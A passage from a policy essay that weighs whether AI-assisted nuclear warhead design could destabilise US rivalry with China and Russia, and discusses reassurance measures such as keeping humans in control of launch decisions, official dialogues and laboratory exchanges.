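Whether a rival acts without evidence depends on how likely it thinks the US weapon is and how much it would lose by responding early or late. Suppose it loses 2 units by responding early and 10 by having no response for four years. If it sees a 30% chance that the United States will build the weapon, waiting has an expected loss of 3 units, so it does better to start now. At 10% the expected loss is 1 unit, so it waits. The two choices are equal at 20%. With the 14-year programme, the rival can wait until it sees evidence.

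Statements about speed can therefore matter even if they are exaggerated. In this example, raising a rival's estimate from 10% to 30% would change its decision, even if nothing changed in the laboratories. The United States would then see the rival's new construction and have to decide whether it was a precaution.

AI might also shorten the rival's response. If it cut the eight years to four, the rival would again have just enough time to answer the five-year programme and would not have to act on suspicion. But the United States would then have less warning of Russian and Chinese programmes, which already worries Generous and colleagues. They write that even modest changes to US warheads typically take a decade, which may be too slow if a rival can find ways to defeat the warheads faster. They suggest preparing a wide variety of ways to retaliate and innovating constantly, but acknowledge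 that "this could invite a destabilizing arms race".

### Why design speed may not matter much

Sceptics can reply that nuclear competition depends mainly on factors other than AI-assisted weapon design, and China's build-up is the best evidence for this. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and has since projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The expansion was well under way before Los Alamos was running o3 or any other frontier model on a classified machine, so AI in American warhead design can't have started it.

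Chinese analysts have been more worried about other uses of AI than about warhead design. Ding and Jiang fear that AI will help the United States find China's mobile missiles and submarines and then intercept whatever survives an attack. A hypothetical example shows why this is more serious than a new warhead. If an attacker destroys 60% of a country's 200 warheads, 80 survive, and if interceptors stop 20 of those, 60 get through. If better surveillance raises the share destroyed to 80%, only 40 survive, and interceptors again stop 20, so the country has lost two-thirds of its ability to retaliate. Giving the attacker a new warhead with similar effects to the old one would leave the original 60 unchanged.

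American officials also stress production. Mark Davis of Los Alamos told the county council in May 2026 that the country was entering a "fourth age of deterrence", with large-scale modernisation and production after the stewardship years. ExchangeMonitor's *LANL exec says nuclear enterprise entering ‘fourth age of deterrence’* (2026) connects the urgency to China's expansion and Russia's posture, and to the demand for at least 30 new pits a year. At 30 pits a year, Los Alamos would need more than three years to make enough for 100 new weapons, even if none went to the W87-1, and a faster design tool would not shorten that time.

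Rivals can also watch the factories, since a plutonium plant takes many years to build and shows up in budgets, court cases and satellite photographs. As long as a new warhead depends on such plants, other countries will have plenty of warning, however quickly the laboratories design it. The ten years of warning in the example would be realistic for a large programme.

This reply is convincing for large numbers of warheads but weaker for the few weapons that NNSA may want for "deterrence gaps", because a small batch could use existing pits and need no new plant. A dozen bombs that could destroy a particular kind of bunker might worry a government more than 100 extra warheads of a familiar type. Such weapons would still need aircraft or missiles to carry them, and often flight tests, both of which foreigners can observe. Faster design therefore seems to create a real but fairly narrow danger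 of an arms race. The danger is greatest for small, unusual programmes, and for now it depends mostly on what rivals believe AI can do.

### Proposals for reassurance

At least one senior weapons official has raised the problem in public. Wilden reports that Webster of Los Alamos said at the January 2026 summit that American modernisation "has to be sensitive to how the rest of the world will react" and to how others perceive it. He was explaining that the weapons programme's experiments and equipment also help the government analyse and influence nuclear behaviour abroad. He proposed no specific steps, but the comment is notable because most of the talk at the meeting was about going faster.

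Governments have made the most progress on keeping humans in control of the decision to launch. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, asked China and Russia to match the American commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons (Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either country to reveal a secret or give up a weapon, which probably made it easier to reach. It doesn't cover the use of AI to design warheads.

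Other efforts to reduce nuclear risks have gone less well. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) report in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that by June 2024 China had given no substantive reply to three American proposals and would not schedule another arms control meeting. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

In May 2026, the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, mentions the agreement. The centre has held unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. Warhead design may be too secret to discuss in the official dialogue, but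 the two sides could at least use it to explain what kinds of work their announcements refer to.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends small steps: confidence-building measures, shared norms, and regular exchanges among governments, laboratories and AI developers. Participants at its February 2026 meeting doubted that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would work for AI. Generous and colleagues favour confidence-building measures covering what AI systems can do and where countries deploy them. They also want rules on attacking AI infrastructure, because a country that believed it was a few months behind might be tempted to bomb its rival's data centres.

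For warhead design, the obvious measure is to announce new programmes early, which the United States already does to some extent in its budget requests. But an announcement made when a programme starts gives less warning as programmes get shorter. To give the rival in the example its full eight years, the United States would have to announce a five-year programme three years before starting it. A limit on the number or type of new weapons would be more useful, because the rival would know how much it might have to respond to, but it would be much harder to negotiate.

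Verifying any promise about the software would be nearly impossible. Arms inspectors are used to counting missiles and examining nuclear facilities, but Ding and Jiang point out that a military AI program can go unnoticed on ordinary computers and change within weeks. They also doubt that inspectors could tell what a model was for, even with access to it. Inspectors would learn more from the later stages of a weapons programme, such as pit production and flight tests, because AI has not eliminated the physical work.

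Hecker argues for contact between the laboratories themselves. In July 1978 Los Alamos received a Chinese delegation interested in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers, and kept it away from classified work. The following January the laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, had dinner with a Chinese physicist he knew as K.C. Wang. When Wang asked about his interests, Agnew said "defense science". He did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Agnew was then invited to China, and after leaving the laboratory he became the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site. He walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples, which helped American scientists study seismic signals from Chinese tests.

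Hecker believes that such cooperation helped China become a more responsible nuclear power, and he rejects the common American view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. Those who hold that view would draw a different lesson from the dinner, at which an American laboratory director talked to a founder of the Chinese bomb programme without knowing it. Such contacts would be harder to arrange now, but the two governments were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites in October 2026. A Chinese visitor would learn almost nothing from seeing Venado's cabinets and far more from touring the pit production line, but NNSA classifies even the number of pits it makes.
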